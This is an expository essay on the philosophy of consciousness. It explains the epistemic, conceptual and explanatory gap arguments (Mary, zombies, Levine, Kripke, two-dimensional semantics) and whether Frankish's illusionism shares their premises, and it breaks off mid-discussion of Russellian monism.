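# The gap arguments for radical realism about consciousness, and whether illusionism can accept them

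## Consciousness, physicalism and three positions on phenomenal properties

Consciousness here means subjective experience, or what it is like for someone to see a colour, smell coffee or have a toothache. Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or wholly constituted by the physical. Many philosophers find the two hard to fit together, because even a complete physical description of a person seems to leave out how that person's experiences feel. Gap arguments move from this apparent omission to the conclusion that physicalism is false and that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Illusionists start from much the same apparent omission, but most of them keep physicalism and conclude that the felt qualities of experience do not exist, although introspection (a person's awareness of his or her own mind) represents experiences as having them.

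The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name "illusionism" as a better label than "eliminativism" in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016), which also set out the case for the view. The article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and was followed by seventeen commentaries and Frankish's reply, *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish 2016). The reply treats four of the commentaries as coming from outright opponents, all of whom think felt qualities are real. Two of them, Katalin Balog and Jesse Prinz, are physicalists. The other two, Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin, reject physicalism as most philosophers understand it. In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* (Goff 2016), Goff was inclined to think illusionism both obviously false and self-defeating, but he still called Frankish's defence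 of it "rigorous and compelling".

In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog objects that Frankish shares a premise with the people he most disagrees with. Explaining that premise, and why a physicalist might want to reject it, requires a few definitions.

### Phenomenal properties

Someone who stares at a patch of deep purple-blue for a minute and then looks at a white wall will see the wall as yellow for a while. The wall is not yellow, and a surgeon would not find a yellow patch in the person's brain. The afterimage shows why one might think the yellow is in the experience, though Frankish (2025) uses it in *Consciousness is not what it seems* to argue against that idea.

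A phenomenal property, or quale (plural qualia), is a felt quality that supposedly determines what it is like to have an experience. Colours and pains are the usual examples, but the class may be much wider. The list in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) includes visualising the Eiffel Tower, feeling a deep regret and thinking that one is late.

Philosophers disagree about how much the term "qualia" implies. David Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, uses it minimally, for the properties that characterise conscious states by what it is like to have them, and holds that any further claim about their nature needs a separate argument. Frankish notes that others describe qualia as simple, private, ineffable (beyond putting into words), immediately apprehended and intrinsic, meaning that an experience has them in itself, whatever its causes and effects. He has since concentrated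 on a single feature. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary he checked in September 2025, the properties he denies are irreducibly subjective, meaning that only the subject of the experience can access them and no third-person description can capture them. The claim that there are no phenomenal properties will seem much stranger to a reader who has the minimal definition in mind than to one who is thinking of the long list.

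The word "experience" needs care for the same reason. Frankish uses it for the mental states that sensory systems directly produce, whatever those states turn out to be like. Everyone in the debate agrees that people have experiences in this sense, but they disagree about whether those experiences have phenomenal properties.

### Physicalism, P and Q

Physicalism allows for properties that physics itself does not mention. Digestion, for example, appears in no equation of physics, but a physicalist can accept it because it consists of molecular processes that physics describes. Frankish therefore calls a property physical if it is either identical with a microphysical property or realised in microphysical properties. *The Abolition of Phenomena* (Balog 2023), a later attack on illusionism, similarly describes physicalism about the mind as the view that creatures are conscious, and have all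 their other mental properties, because of the complex ways in which their physical properties are arranged.

P stands for the complete fundamental physical description of the world, including its laws. Q stands for any positive truth about phenomenal properties, such as that someone is now in pain. A positive truth is about the presence of something, not its absence. Q is restricted to positive truths because P does not include the claim that nothing exists beyond what it describes. A world could match P exactly and also contain ghosts, so a negative truth such as "there are no ghosts" does not follow from P even if physicalism is true of the actual world.

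Physicalism requires that P necessitate Q, meaning that P could not be true while Q was false. Chalmers reports wide agreement that if physicalism is true, P necessitates every truth, perhaps with minor qualifications. On this view, the same particles and laws could not exist without the pain. This requirement concerns what is possible and leaves open whether someone who knew P could see why Q holds. Much of the disagreement between Balog and Frankish is about whether physicalists must also make that connection intelligible.

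### Three positions

Frankish introduces the options with a comparison. Suppose scientists came across what looked like psychokinesis, the power to move objects by thought alone. Current science leaves no room for such a power, so they could react in roughly three ways. They could accept that the power is real and revise science to include it, perhaps by positing psychic forces that physics had missed. They could accept that people move things with their unaided minds but argue that known forces, such as electromagnetism, explain how. Or they could deny that anybody has the power and look for the trick that makes it seem real.

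The same options exist for phenomenal properties:

| Position | Are phenomenal properties real? | What has to be explained, and with what |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | Yes | The properties themselves, with major theoretical innovation |
| Conservative realism | Yes, and they are physical | The properties themselves, with present cognitive science or modest extensions of it |
| Illusionism | No | Why experiences seem to have them, with the same conservative resources |

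Illusionists therefore agree with radical realists that phenomenal properties seem anomalous, and with conservative realists that science should not be fundamentally revised to accommodate them. They replace what Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all, with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties if they have none.

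Frankish counts more views as radical realism than Balog does. Frankish includes four groups: dualists, who hold that phenomenal properties exist in addition to physical ones; neutral monists, who hold that mind and matter both derive from something that is in itself neither; mysterians, who think that consciousness has an explanation humans may never be able to grasp; and those who appeal to new physics. All four consider existing theory inadequate, though Frankish adds in a footnote that some radical theories may be physicalist. Balog uses the term only for dualism and neutral monism. The narrower use suits the gap arguments better, because those arguments are supposed to show that physicalism is false, and mysterians and those who appeal to new physics need not agree that it is. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "radical realism" means dualism, neutral monism and similar views.

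### Strong and weak illusionism

Many physicalists say that people are under some illusion about consciousness. On a typical view of this kind, pain really has a felt quality, and that quality is a physical property of the brain, but introspection makes it seem private, ineffable and intrinsic when it is none of these. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and remarks that it could equally be called weak realism. Balog writes that she has no quarrel with weak illusionism, and she defends a view of the same sort.

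Strong illusionism denies that experiences have any felt quality. It holds that we are wrong to think there are phenomenal properties at all, physical or otherwise, not that introspection misrepresents properties we do have. Frankish defends this view and Balog attacks it, and "illusionism" without a qualifier refers to it.

Weak and strong illusionism can be hard to tell apart, since both say that introspection responds to physical properties of the brain and misrepresents them. Frankish separates them by introducing the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a non-phenomenal physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. When someone sees a ripe tomato, for example, quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property of the experience typically triggers the introspective representation of phenomenal redness. It may be a messy, complicated property with no unity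 apart from this effect. There is nothing "feely" about it, in Frankish's word, and explaining it raises no special difficulty. Strong illusionists hold that the introspectable properties of experience are all of this kind. Weak illusionists have to say that there is something more, or their view is no different from strong illusionism. Similarly, if people could only create the impression of psychokinesis, it would be misleading to say that they had psychokinetic powers.

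Frankish uses soft-drink names for the same distinctions. Classic qualia are ineffable, intrinsic and private. Diet qualia, the weak illusionist's kind, are supposed to be genuinely qualitative without having those features. Zero qualia are the quasi-phenomenal properties. Frankish doubts that anyone can define diet qualia so that they are more than zero qualia but a physicalist can still explain them. If he is right, conservative realism is ruled out and the choice is between radical realism and illusionism. Balog's whole case depends on Frankish being wrong about this.

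Frankish, a strong illusionist, does not deny that people are in pain, or that they are conscious in an inclusive sense that leaves open whether their states are phenomenal or quasi-phenomenal. According to the Closer To Truth summary, he compares consciousness to a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect of light on water droplets but illusory as a coloured arch standing at some place in the landscape.

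### Four claims that cannot all be true

The abstract of Balog's commentary, on PhilPeople's *Katalin Balog* page, picks out two premises that she thinks Frankish takes over from the gap arguments. Adding physicalism and realism to them, and tidying the wording, gives four claims:

1. Phenomenal truths are not perspicuously explicable from physical truths.
2. Every truth is perspicuously explicable from the fundamental truths about the world.
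3. The fundamental truths are all physical.
4. There are phenomenal truths.

"Perspicuously explicable" means explicable without an explanatory gap. Each claim has able defenders, but the four conflict. Claim (4) implies that there is at least one phenomenal truth. Suppose it is that Anna is in pain. The fundamental truths perspicuously explain why she is in pain, by (2), and they are all physical, by (3). So physical truths perspicuously explain why she is in pain, which contradicts (1). Any three of the claims are consistent, and together they entail that the fourth is false. A gap argument of this form assumes (1), (2) and (4) and concludes that (3) is false, while the illusionist reasoning that Balog criticises assumes (1), (2) and (3) and concludes that (4) is false.

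Analytic functionalists reject (1). They hold that the concept of a conscious state is the concept of a state with a certain causal role. On a simple version of this view, to be in pain is to be in a state that bodily damage tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing and avoidance. Anyone who could show from P that Anna is in a state with that role would have fully explained her pain.

Chalmers groups analytic functionalists with eliminativists, who say that there are no phenomenal truths, and calls the difference between them terminological. Both agree that people can report and control their mental states and deny that people are conscious in any further sense, but they differ over which of these senses the word "conscious" should have. On this classification, an illusionist would also reject (1), since there can be no gap between physical and phenomenal truths if there are no phenomenal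 truths. But Frankish insists, as radical realists do, that phenomenal properties resist functional analysis. To distinguish him from the functionalists, we have to read (1) as the conditional that if there were a phenomenal truth, the physical truths would not perspicuously explain it, which an illusionist can accept but a functionalist cannot. The four claims still conflict on this reading.

Balog gives up (2). She agrees that there is a gap that no advance in neuroscience will close, but denies that it counts against physicalism. She holds that a purely physical mind could think about its own experiences in a way that cuts those thoughts off from scientific ones, so that some truths about a wholly physical world would have no perspicuous explanation in physical terms. If qualia did turn out to be incompatible with physicalism, she says she would give up physicalism, claim (3), and keep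 qualia.

Radical realists give up (3). Dualists hold that the fundamental truths include some about phenomenal properties, or about laws that tie these properties to brains. In the version of panpsychism that Balog describes, the intrinsic nature of fundamental physical things is itself conscious, so physics again leaves out some fundamental truths. Frankish also counts Russellian monism, a closely related view, as radical, though he notes that some people classify it as a form of physicalism. Mysterians and believers in new physics fit this description less neatly. If P is the complete physical description, not just what physicists know today, then someone who expects a future physics to explain pain is doubting (1). So is a mysterian who thinks that a perspicuous physical explanation exists but is beyond human understanding.

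Illusionists give up (4), and they can consistently give up another claim as well. In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, from the same special issue, Tartaglia (2016) calls illusionism "an important insight" but rejects physicalism, so he denies both (3) and (4). Frankish concedes that illusionism does not entail physicalism, but he sees no reason to follow Tartaglia, and he keeps (3).

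## Three gaps between physical and phenomenal descriptions

Claim (1), that phenomenal truths are not perspicuously explicable from physical truths, asserts an explanatory gap. Philosophers usually discuss it together with two others, and Balog treats all three as gaps between physical and phenomenal descriptions of the world:

- **Epistemic gap:** knowing all the physical truths does not seem to put someone in a position to know the phenomenal truths.
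- **Conceptual gap:** no phenomenal truth seems to follow from the physical truths by reasoning about concepts alone.
- **Explanatory gap:** the physical truths do not seem to explain why a brain state feels the way it does.

The definitions include the word "seem" because some philosophers deny that there are any such gaps. Each gap has a classic example.

### Mary and the epistemic gap

Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. He sorts them the same way every time, even after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, and he explains that he sees two colours where other people see one. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour is like. If surgeons could then give other people Fred's kind of colour vision, those people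 would expect to find out. So the scientists must not have known everything about Fred's experience.

Jackson then makes the same point with familiar colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how the nervous system then produces the sentence "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

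Jackson uses "physical" broadly, to cover the functional role of brain states (what causes them and what they cause) and anything else that a clever enough person could work out from the sciences. One therefore cannot answer him by saying that Mary had the facts but had not yet put them together. Jackson concluded that physicalism is false, but the epistemic gap is only the weaker claim that Mary could not have known what seeing red is like from her physical knowledge alone. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers first uses her story to support this weaker claim. He allows that Mary might find out by manipulating her own brain, but then she would not have reasoned her way to the answer.

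David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that Mary gains an ability, such as the ability to recognise red things by sight, and does not learn a truth. Someone can lack an ability without being ignorant of any fact. If they are right, Mary's story does not reveal an epistemic gap, because that gap concerns truths. Chalmers replies that Mary seems to discover something about how the world is. He adds that most critics of Jackson's argument concede this and object only to the conclusion about physicalism.

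Mary has never seen red, so her ignorance might simply be due to lacking a concept she needs to think about the experience in the right way. Nobody can work out a truth without the concepts involved in it. Another of Chalmers's examples avoids this difficulty. Suppose a computer about as intelligent as a dog sorts colours much as humans do. Someone who has seen red all her life and knows every detail of the computer's circuits would still not know whether it experiences anything when its camera points at a rose, or whether any such experience is like her own.

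### Zombies and the conceptual gap

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a person but has no phenomenal properties. Chalmers describes himself looking at green trees, eating a chocolate bar and feeling a dull ache in his right shoulder. His zombie twin's brain is in the same state, so the twin detects the trees, enjoys the chocolate in the sense that he reaches for more, and complains about his shoulder, but there is nothing it is like to be him.

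Chalmers does not think zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature, and he expects that any real duplicate of him would be conscious. He uses the example only to show that the description of a zombie contains no contradiction. If "someone is in pain" followed from P by reasoning about concepts, then a world where P is true and nobody is in pain would be contradictory, like a world with married bachelors. Chalmers compares zombies with a mile-high unicycle, which is coherent even though nobody will ever build one. In his view, anyone who thinks there is a hidden contradiction has to give some idea of where it lies.

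Chalmers also tries to make the description easier to accept in stages. He first imagines the people of a large nation organising themselves to copy the workings of one brain, with each person acting as a neuron and radio links serving as synapses. He suspects that such a system would be conscious, but someone who denied it would not be contradicting herself. The same goes for a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons. Chalmers then argues that replacing the chips with neurons, while keeping the organisation the same, cannot introduce a contradiction, because the concept of experience has no more to do with neurons than with silicon.

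Even if zombies are incoherent, there is a conceptual gap if a physical duplicate of someone could, without contradiction, have *different* experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Someone who finds this inverted spectrum coherent but zombies incoherent could accept that physical truths explain why there is experience at all, but not why a given experience has the character it has.

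### What "conceivable" means

Philosophers who argue from zombies need a stricter notion of conceivability than the everyday one, on which something is conceivable if we are not sure that it is impossible. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers distinguishes several notions of conceivability, and two of his distinctions matter for the arguments below.

A statement is prima facie conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out by a priori reasoning on first consideration. It is ideally conceivable if nobody could rule it out a priori, however well they reasoned. "2 + 2 = 5" is not conceivable in either sense. The denial of a difficult theorem is prima facie conceivable for most people but not ideally conceivable, because a good enough mathematician could refute it. "There is a flying pig" is prima facie conceivable and almost certainly ideally conceivable.

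These are both kinds of *negative* conceivability, since they concern what reasoning fails to rule out. *Positive* conceivability requires more, namely that someone can coherently imagine a situation in which the statement is true. In the ideal version, the situation must stay coherent however much detail is added. It is easy to think one has imagined such a situation when one has not. For example, someone may try to imagine that Fermat's last theorem is false by picturing mathematicians announcing a counterexample, but since the theorem is true, he has only pictured mathematicians making a mistake.

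There is a conceptual gap if Q does not follow a priori from P, or equivalently, if "P and not Q" is ideally negatively conceivable. When Chalmers says without qualification that zombies are conceivable, he means ideally conceivable. Finding no contradiction after a few minutes' thought is evidence of ideal conceivability but does not establish it. Whether ideal conceivability shows that something is possible is a further question.

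### Levine and the explanatory gap

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine 1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" in reworking an argument by Saul Kripke. Kripke compared the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain, with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. On his theory, such identities are necessary if they are true, yet both seem as though they could have been false. Heat gives this impression because when people think they are imagining heat without moving molecules, they are really imagining something else that causes the same sensations. But a sensation that feels like pain is pain, so this explanation does not work for pain, and Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

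Levine thinks this conclusion is too strong. He accepts that pain might be identical with C-fibre firing but argues that the identity would leave something unexplained. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes things feel warm, expands the mercury in thermometers and so on. Chemistry and physics explain how moving molecules do these things, leaving nothing about heat to explain except the sensation of warmth, which raises the same problem as pain. C-fibre firing might similarly explain how an injury leads someone to pull a hand away, but it would not explain why the state responsible feels the way pain does. Nothing about C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling better than some other one. For the same reason, Levine says, we can imagine the experience of red accompanying the physical process behind seeing green as easily as we can imagine the experience of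 green accompanying it.

Every explanation stops somewhere. Levine accepts the value of the gravitational constant, which physicists do not derive from any deeper law, as a brute fact. He resists treating the link between C-fibres and pain the same way because consciousness appears only in large, highly organised physical systems. A physicalist expects brute facts in fundamental physics, but it would be odd to find them at the level of brains. This seems right, though it assumes that the physicalist owes an intelligible mechanism for everything above the fundamental level, and Levine admits that he has no theory of when a demand for intelligibility is appropriate.

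The gap also affects whether we can tell if other creatures feel pain. Aliens might behave just as humans do when hurt but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open where human C-fibres would fire. Pain might be C-fibre firing, in which case the aliens do not feel it, or it might be the state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves, in which case they do. An explanation of why C-fibre firing feels painful would show which of its properties mattered, and we could then check whether the aliens had them. Without such an explanation, Levine thinks, no evidence could decide between the two hypotheses.

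He does not conclude that physicalism is false, but the only escape he sees for a physicalist is to deny or dissolve the intuition behind the difficulty, as Frankish did thirty-three years later. That would mean moving closer to eliminating qualia than many physicalists would like.

### Whether one gap can exist without the others

The epistemic and conceptual gaps are hard to separate if we ignore human limitations. If Q followed a priori from P, anyone who knew P, had the right concepts and reasoned well enough could come to know Q, so there would be no epistemic gap in principle. If Q does not follow a priori, no one can deduce it from P alone, though a person may still know Q in another way, most obviously by having the experience herself.

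The explanatory gap differs from the conceptual gap because we can sometimes explain something without being able to deduce it. David Papineau reports that Chalmers has always seen the explanatory gap as a consequence of the conceptual one. On this view, phenomenal facts look unexplained because people cannot derive them a priori from physical knowledge. Papineau (2011) disagrees, arguing that there seems to be a gap only because people are intuitively convinced that dualism is true. If he is right, a physicalist could grant that phenomenal truths do not follow a priori from P, fully accept that pain is a certain brain state, and find nothing left to explain. The disagreement matters for claim (2) because a philosopher who thinks explanation requires a priori derivation will demand much more from physicalism than one who does not.

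### Other limits on what people can know

These gaps differ from ordinary scientific ignorance. Neuroscientists do not yet know how the brain stores every memory, but they know roughly what sort of discovery they need. Mary already has the results of every such discovery. Nobody could in practice deduce facts about the weather or the economy from facts about particles, but that is no objection to the gaps. Chalmers points out that someone who knew all the microphysical facts and had unlimited time could in principle work out that a man was carrying an umbrella. He says there is a philosophical problem of other minds but no problem of "other lives" or "other economies", since external evidence is enough to settle whether something is alive.

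A second limit concerns knowledge of one's own place in the world. A reader cannot learn where he is from a complete map of a city alone, and Chalmers cannot learn that he is David Chalmers from a complete physical description of the universe. Such truths do not follow from P. Jackson separates them from the truths that interest him. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the extra colour, and everyone should accept, whatever they think about qualia, that no amount of information about Fred, physical or otherwise, would give anybody else that first-person knowledge. Jackson's complaint is that other people also do not know what Fred's experience is like, which is a fact about the experience and not about who is having it. Chalmers grants that the fact expressed by "I am David Chalmers" may have no physical explanation either. But he calls it "thin" beside the facts about consciousness, and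 accepting it as basic would not change the physicalist picture much.

The third limit is imagination. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, and he wrote as if this were partly because bats are too unlike people for us to extrapolate from our own experiences. Jackson finds no objection to physicalism in this, because physicalists make no special claims about how well people can imagine things. If physicalism were true, he argues, Mary and the scientists who study Fred would already have the information and would not need to imagine anything. Balog argues in *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock* that something can be conceivable even if nobody can imagine it. Perhaps nobody can picture a space with eleven dimensions, but no a priori reasoning rules it out, so it is conceivable in the relevant sense.

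### Denying the gaps

Some physicalists think that the examples are misleading and that the gaps do not exist. Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that people who hear about Mary imagine that she knows a great deal about colour vision, when they are supposed to imagine that she knows *everything* physical about it. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She recognises that it is the wrong colour because she knows in complete detail how blue and yellow objects would affect her nervous system, including what thoughts each would give her. Dennett similarly argues that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate the task and end up imagining something that is not a physical duplicate of a person.

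Dennett is surely right that nobody can imagine all the physical facts about a brain. Chalmers agrees, but does not think we need to. He argues that if billions of neurons make a difference to the concept of experience, they must do so through what they enable a person to do, such as perceive, categorise and report. We can imagine a creature that does all of these things as well as we like, and the question of whether it has experiences remains open. Dennett's example of Mary and the blue banana does not settle the matter either, because she could identify the colour from her own reactions and still be surprised by what it is like to see it. To rule this out, Dennett must also claim that once she knows all about her reactions, there is nothing more to know.

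Analytic functionalists make that claim, since they take words such as "pain" to have functional definitions. Jackson came to hold a related view and gave up the knowledge argument. In a 2003 paper, excerpted on the course page *Jackson quotes* (2009), he appeals to representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends on how it represents the world. When Mary sees a tomato, her experience represents the tomato as red. Jackson says that she will think she has learnt something new about the world only if she confuses a property that her experience represents with one that something actually has. On his view, she enters a new kind of representational state, and knowing what it is like to be in that state is presumably being able to recognise, remember and imagine it.

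In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson compares qualia to motion. According to one theory, motion is just being at different places at different times. Whether someone could deduce all the facts about motion from facts about positions depends on whether anything in the actual world is a better candidate for being motion. Similarly, he thinks someone could deduce qualia from the physical facts in the actual world, though not in some other possible worlds. He grants that this is contrary to how things appear.

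Chalmers has two main replies to functional definitions of consciousness. One is that they change the subject. If "conscious" meant "able to report one's own states", then explaining the reports would explain consciousness, and he compares this to achieving world peace by defining "world peace" as "a ham sandwich". The other is that functional concepts have vague boundaries. It is partly up to us whether to say that bacteria learn, but Chalmers thinks it is not up to us whether a mouse has experiences. Neither reply will persuade a committed functionalist, who will say that the definition captures the subject and that consciousness may have vague boundaries too.

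The disagreement is largely about how much it matters that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. For centuries nobody could find a contradiction in supposing that Fermat's last theorem was false, though there was one. But mathematicians knew what a proof would have to look like. Functionalists have to produce a definition of pain that people will recognise as what they meant all along, and the failure of the obvious candidates is some evidence that no such definition exists. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, points out that functionalists must also explain why the gaps seem to exist if they do not, which is close to the illusion problem.

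### How many people see a gap

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers to 100 questions. Of those who answered the question on zombies, about 16% called them inconceivable, 37% conceivable but not possible, and 24% possible. Roughly three-fifths therefore accepted that zombies are conceivable. According to the blog post *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 62% thought there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30% thought there is not. Yet only 22% were dualists and fewer than 8% panpsychists, while 33% were functionalists and 13% identity theorists, who identify conscious states with brain states. Many philosophers evidently see a gap but do not think it refutes physicalism.

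The figures do not show exactly how many people deny the gaps. "Functionalist" may cover both those who think pain has a functional definition and those who think scientists could discover that pain is a functional state. Only the first group has to deny a conceptual gap. It is also unclear whether everyone who called zombies conceivable meant ideally conceivable.

Evidence about people without philosophical training is more mixed. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2018), Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo described six studies of which mental phenomena people think science could fully explain. Participants were more doubtful about phenomena that a person can know by introspection, such as feeling empathy, than about phenomena such as reaching for an object, as one would expect if they felt an explanatory gap. But they were also more doubtful about phenomena that seemed to make humans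 special, so some of their doubt may have had nothing to do with phenomenal properties.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers about a simple robot. The philosophers tended to say that it neither saw red nor felt pain, whereas the non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery drew the more sceptical conclusion that most people do not group colours and pains together as philosophers do when they talk about phenomenal properties. But the non-philosophers may have taken "saw red" to mean only that the robot could detect red things.

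Neither kind of evidence can show whether phenomenal truths follow a priori from physical ones, because a majority can miss a valid proof or believe in one that does not exist. Jackson conceded in 1982 that "head-counting may seem a poor approach" to such questions, but he wanted an argument whose premises would convince as many people as possible, and for that purpose it matters how many people share an intuition. It also matters to illusionists, because their answer to the illusion problem should be quite different if belief in phenomenal properties comes naturally to everyone than if people mostly acquire it by studying philosophy.

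## How the gaps are used to argue against physicalism

A physicalist can consistently accept a conceptual gap by holding that zombies are conceivable but not possible, because the gaps concern what people can know, deduce or explain, while physicalism is about what exists. An argument from a gap to the falsity of physicalism therefore needs a further premise to connect the two. Balog finds that all the main arguments of this kind have one premise that describes a gap and another that links it to the nature of the world.

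### Three arguments and their linking premises

A simple version of the zombie argument, which Balog takes from Chalmers, has four premises:

1. P and not Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If Q is true and P and not Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Q is true.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The second premise is the link from conceivability to possibility. The third follows from physicalism's requirement that P necessitate Q. Chalmers explains this with an image from Kripke. If a zombie world is possible, then God still had work to do after fixing the physical facts. The argument does not depend on zombies, because it would be enough to conceive of a physical duplicate who, for one moment, experiences a slightly different shade in the background of her visual field.

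People often state the knowledge argument in one step: Mary knows all the physical facts but not all the phenomenal facts, so some phenomenal facts are not physical. Chalmers thinks this version fails, even though he accepts its conclusion, because "physical fact" is ambiguous. Narrowly physical facts are those that a science such as microphysics states. Broadly physical facts include everything that the narrow ones necessitate. Mary has learnt the narrow facts, but a physicalist only has to say that phenomenal facts are broadly physical, and we cannot assume that Mary knows all of those. His repaired version relies on her being a perfect reasoner:

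1. By reasoning alone, Mary can work out anything that follows a priori from the narrowly physical facts.
2. There are phenomenal facts that she still could not know.
3. The narrowly physical facts necessitate a phenomenal fact only if someone could deduce it from them.
4. Therefore, the narrowly physical facts do not necessitate all the phenomenal facts, and physicalism is false.

The knowledge argument moves from what is deducible to what is necessary. Mary may lack the concept of an experience of red, so Chalmers prefers to treat her story as evidence for the more general claim that Q does not follow a priori from P. If that claim replaces the first two premises, the knowledge argument is equivalent to the zombie argument with "conceivable" in its negative sense.

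Many physicalists reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Chalmers answers with a less technical version of the link, which says that anyone who gains new knowledge of an old fact also learns a new fact. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly. When she finds out that Clark Kent can fly, she is arguably learning the same fact in a new way, but she also learns a new fact, that someone who works for the *Daily Planet* can fly. If Mary's discovery is like that, she must also learn a fact she did not know before. The principle needs an exception for knowledge of who or where one is, and it must be limited to knowledge that the person could not have deduced from what she already knew.

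The argument from the explanatory gap goes further than Levine did, since he did not conclude that physicalism is false. With the principle that PhilPeople's abstract of Balog's commentary attributes to the gap arguments, it becomes:

1. Physical truths do not perspicuously explain Q.
2. Every truth is perspicuously explicable from the fundamental truths.
3. Q is true.
4. Therefore, some fundamental truths are not physical.

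The explicability principle is the link in this argument, and unlike the links in the other two, it does not refer to possibility or necessity.

In all three arguments, the premises about the gap and the link are a priori if true. Only Q depends on experience. Balog therefore rewrites the zombie argument to conclude that if Q is true, physicalism is false. If the argument is sound, pure reasoning can establish that no wholly physical being is conscious, and no discovery about the brain could change that.

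### Kripke on heat and pain

The claim that whatever is conceivable is possible faces an obvious counterexample. Nobody can show by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so "water is not H2O" is conceivable. But Kripke persuaded most philosophers that if water is in fact H2O, it could not have been anything else.

Kripke's treatment of heat suggests how to repair the link between conceivability and possibility. People who seem to conceive of heat without moving molecules are conceiving of a possible situation but misdescribing it. Since we can't make this mistake about pain, Kripke thought that if we can conceive of C-fibres firing without pain, they could fire without it, and so pain is not identical to C-fibre firing.

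This argument applies to only some forms of materialism. As Levine recalls in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, materialists soon replied that mental states may be functional states, which many physical systems could realise. A functionalist expects some creatures to feel pain without having C-fibres.

Chalmers also finds a mistake in the argument. On his reading, Kripke assumes that when an identity seems as though it could have been false, someone could be in exactly our epistemic situation while the corresponding statement is false for them. Suppose Chalmers uses "Bill" to name whatever colour quality he is now experiencing at the centre of his visual field, and the quality is phenomenal blueness. "Bill is phenomenal blueness" seems as though it could have been false, just as "heat is the motion of molecules" does. But anyone in exactly his epistemic situation is also experiencing blue,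 so the statement is true for them too. A physicalist can say that "pain is C-fibre firing" is likewise true for anyone in exactly our epistemic situation, even though it seems as though it could have been false.

### Two ways of evaluating "water"

Chalmers's own version relies on two-dimensional semantics, a theory that evaluates each expression at possible worlds in two ways. Imagine a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O.

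First, we can suppose that our own world turns out to be like that, so that chemists were wrong and the liquid we call water has always been XYZ. We should then conclude that water is XYZ. This is called considering the world as actual. Second, we can take it as settled that our water is H2O and ask how to describe a world that merely might have existed. On Kripke's view, that world has no water, only a liquid that resembles it. This is called considering the world as counterfactual.

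The *primary intension* of "water" is the function that gives, for each world considered as actual, what the word picks out there, which is roughly the watery liquid. Its *secondary intension* gives what the word picks out in each world considered as counterfactual, which is always H2O. Sentences have both kinds of intension too, with truth values in place of objects. At the XYZ world, the primary intension of "water is not H2O" is true and its secondary intension is false. Chalmers calls a statement primarily possible if its primary intension is true at some world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. (Strictly, a world considered as actual needs a marked person and time, to give "I" and "now" something to refer to.)

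Chalmers can now state the link more carefully, as the claim that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible. "Water is not H2O" is no longer a counterexample, because the XYZ world makes it primarily possible. "Bill is not phenomenal blueness" is also primarily possible, because if Chalmers learnt that he was experiencing red, he should conclude that Bill is phenomenal redness. The denial of a difficult theorem is not a counterexample either, since an ideal reasoner could refute it.

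But physicalism is a claim about secondary possibility. It requires that the physical properties of our world could not have existed without its phenomenal properties, whatever people might have concluded if the world had turned out differently. The revised argument therefore has an extra step:

1. P and not Q is ideally conceivable.
2. If P and not Q is ideally conceivable, it is primarily possible.
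3. If P and not Q is primarily possible, then it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P and not Q is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

As before, the argument assumes that Q is true. The case for the third premise starts with statements whose two intensions coincide, which are primarily possible exactly when they are secondarily possible. Chalmers thinks the two intensions do coincide for phenomenal terms, for Kripke's reason that anything that feels like pain is pain. Robert Schroer has argued that this is doubtful, but Chalmers does not think the argument depends on it. If the intensions differed, physicalism might be true of pain itself, but the same reasoning would apply to the properties by which people pick pain out. Physical terms are more of a problem for him.

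### How Russellian monism escapes

Physics describes mass by what it does, such as making things resist acceleration and attract one another. The primary intension of "mass" therefore plausibly picks out whatever property plays this role in a given world. Its secondary intension may instead pick out the particular property that plays the role in ours. If so, there could be a world in which a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", does everything mass does here. That world would fit P when considered as actual, but would not contain the physical properties of our world.

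Perhaps the zombies people conceive of belong to a world with the structure of our physics but different underlying properties. If so, their possibility would not show that *our* physical properties could exist without consciousness.

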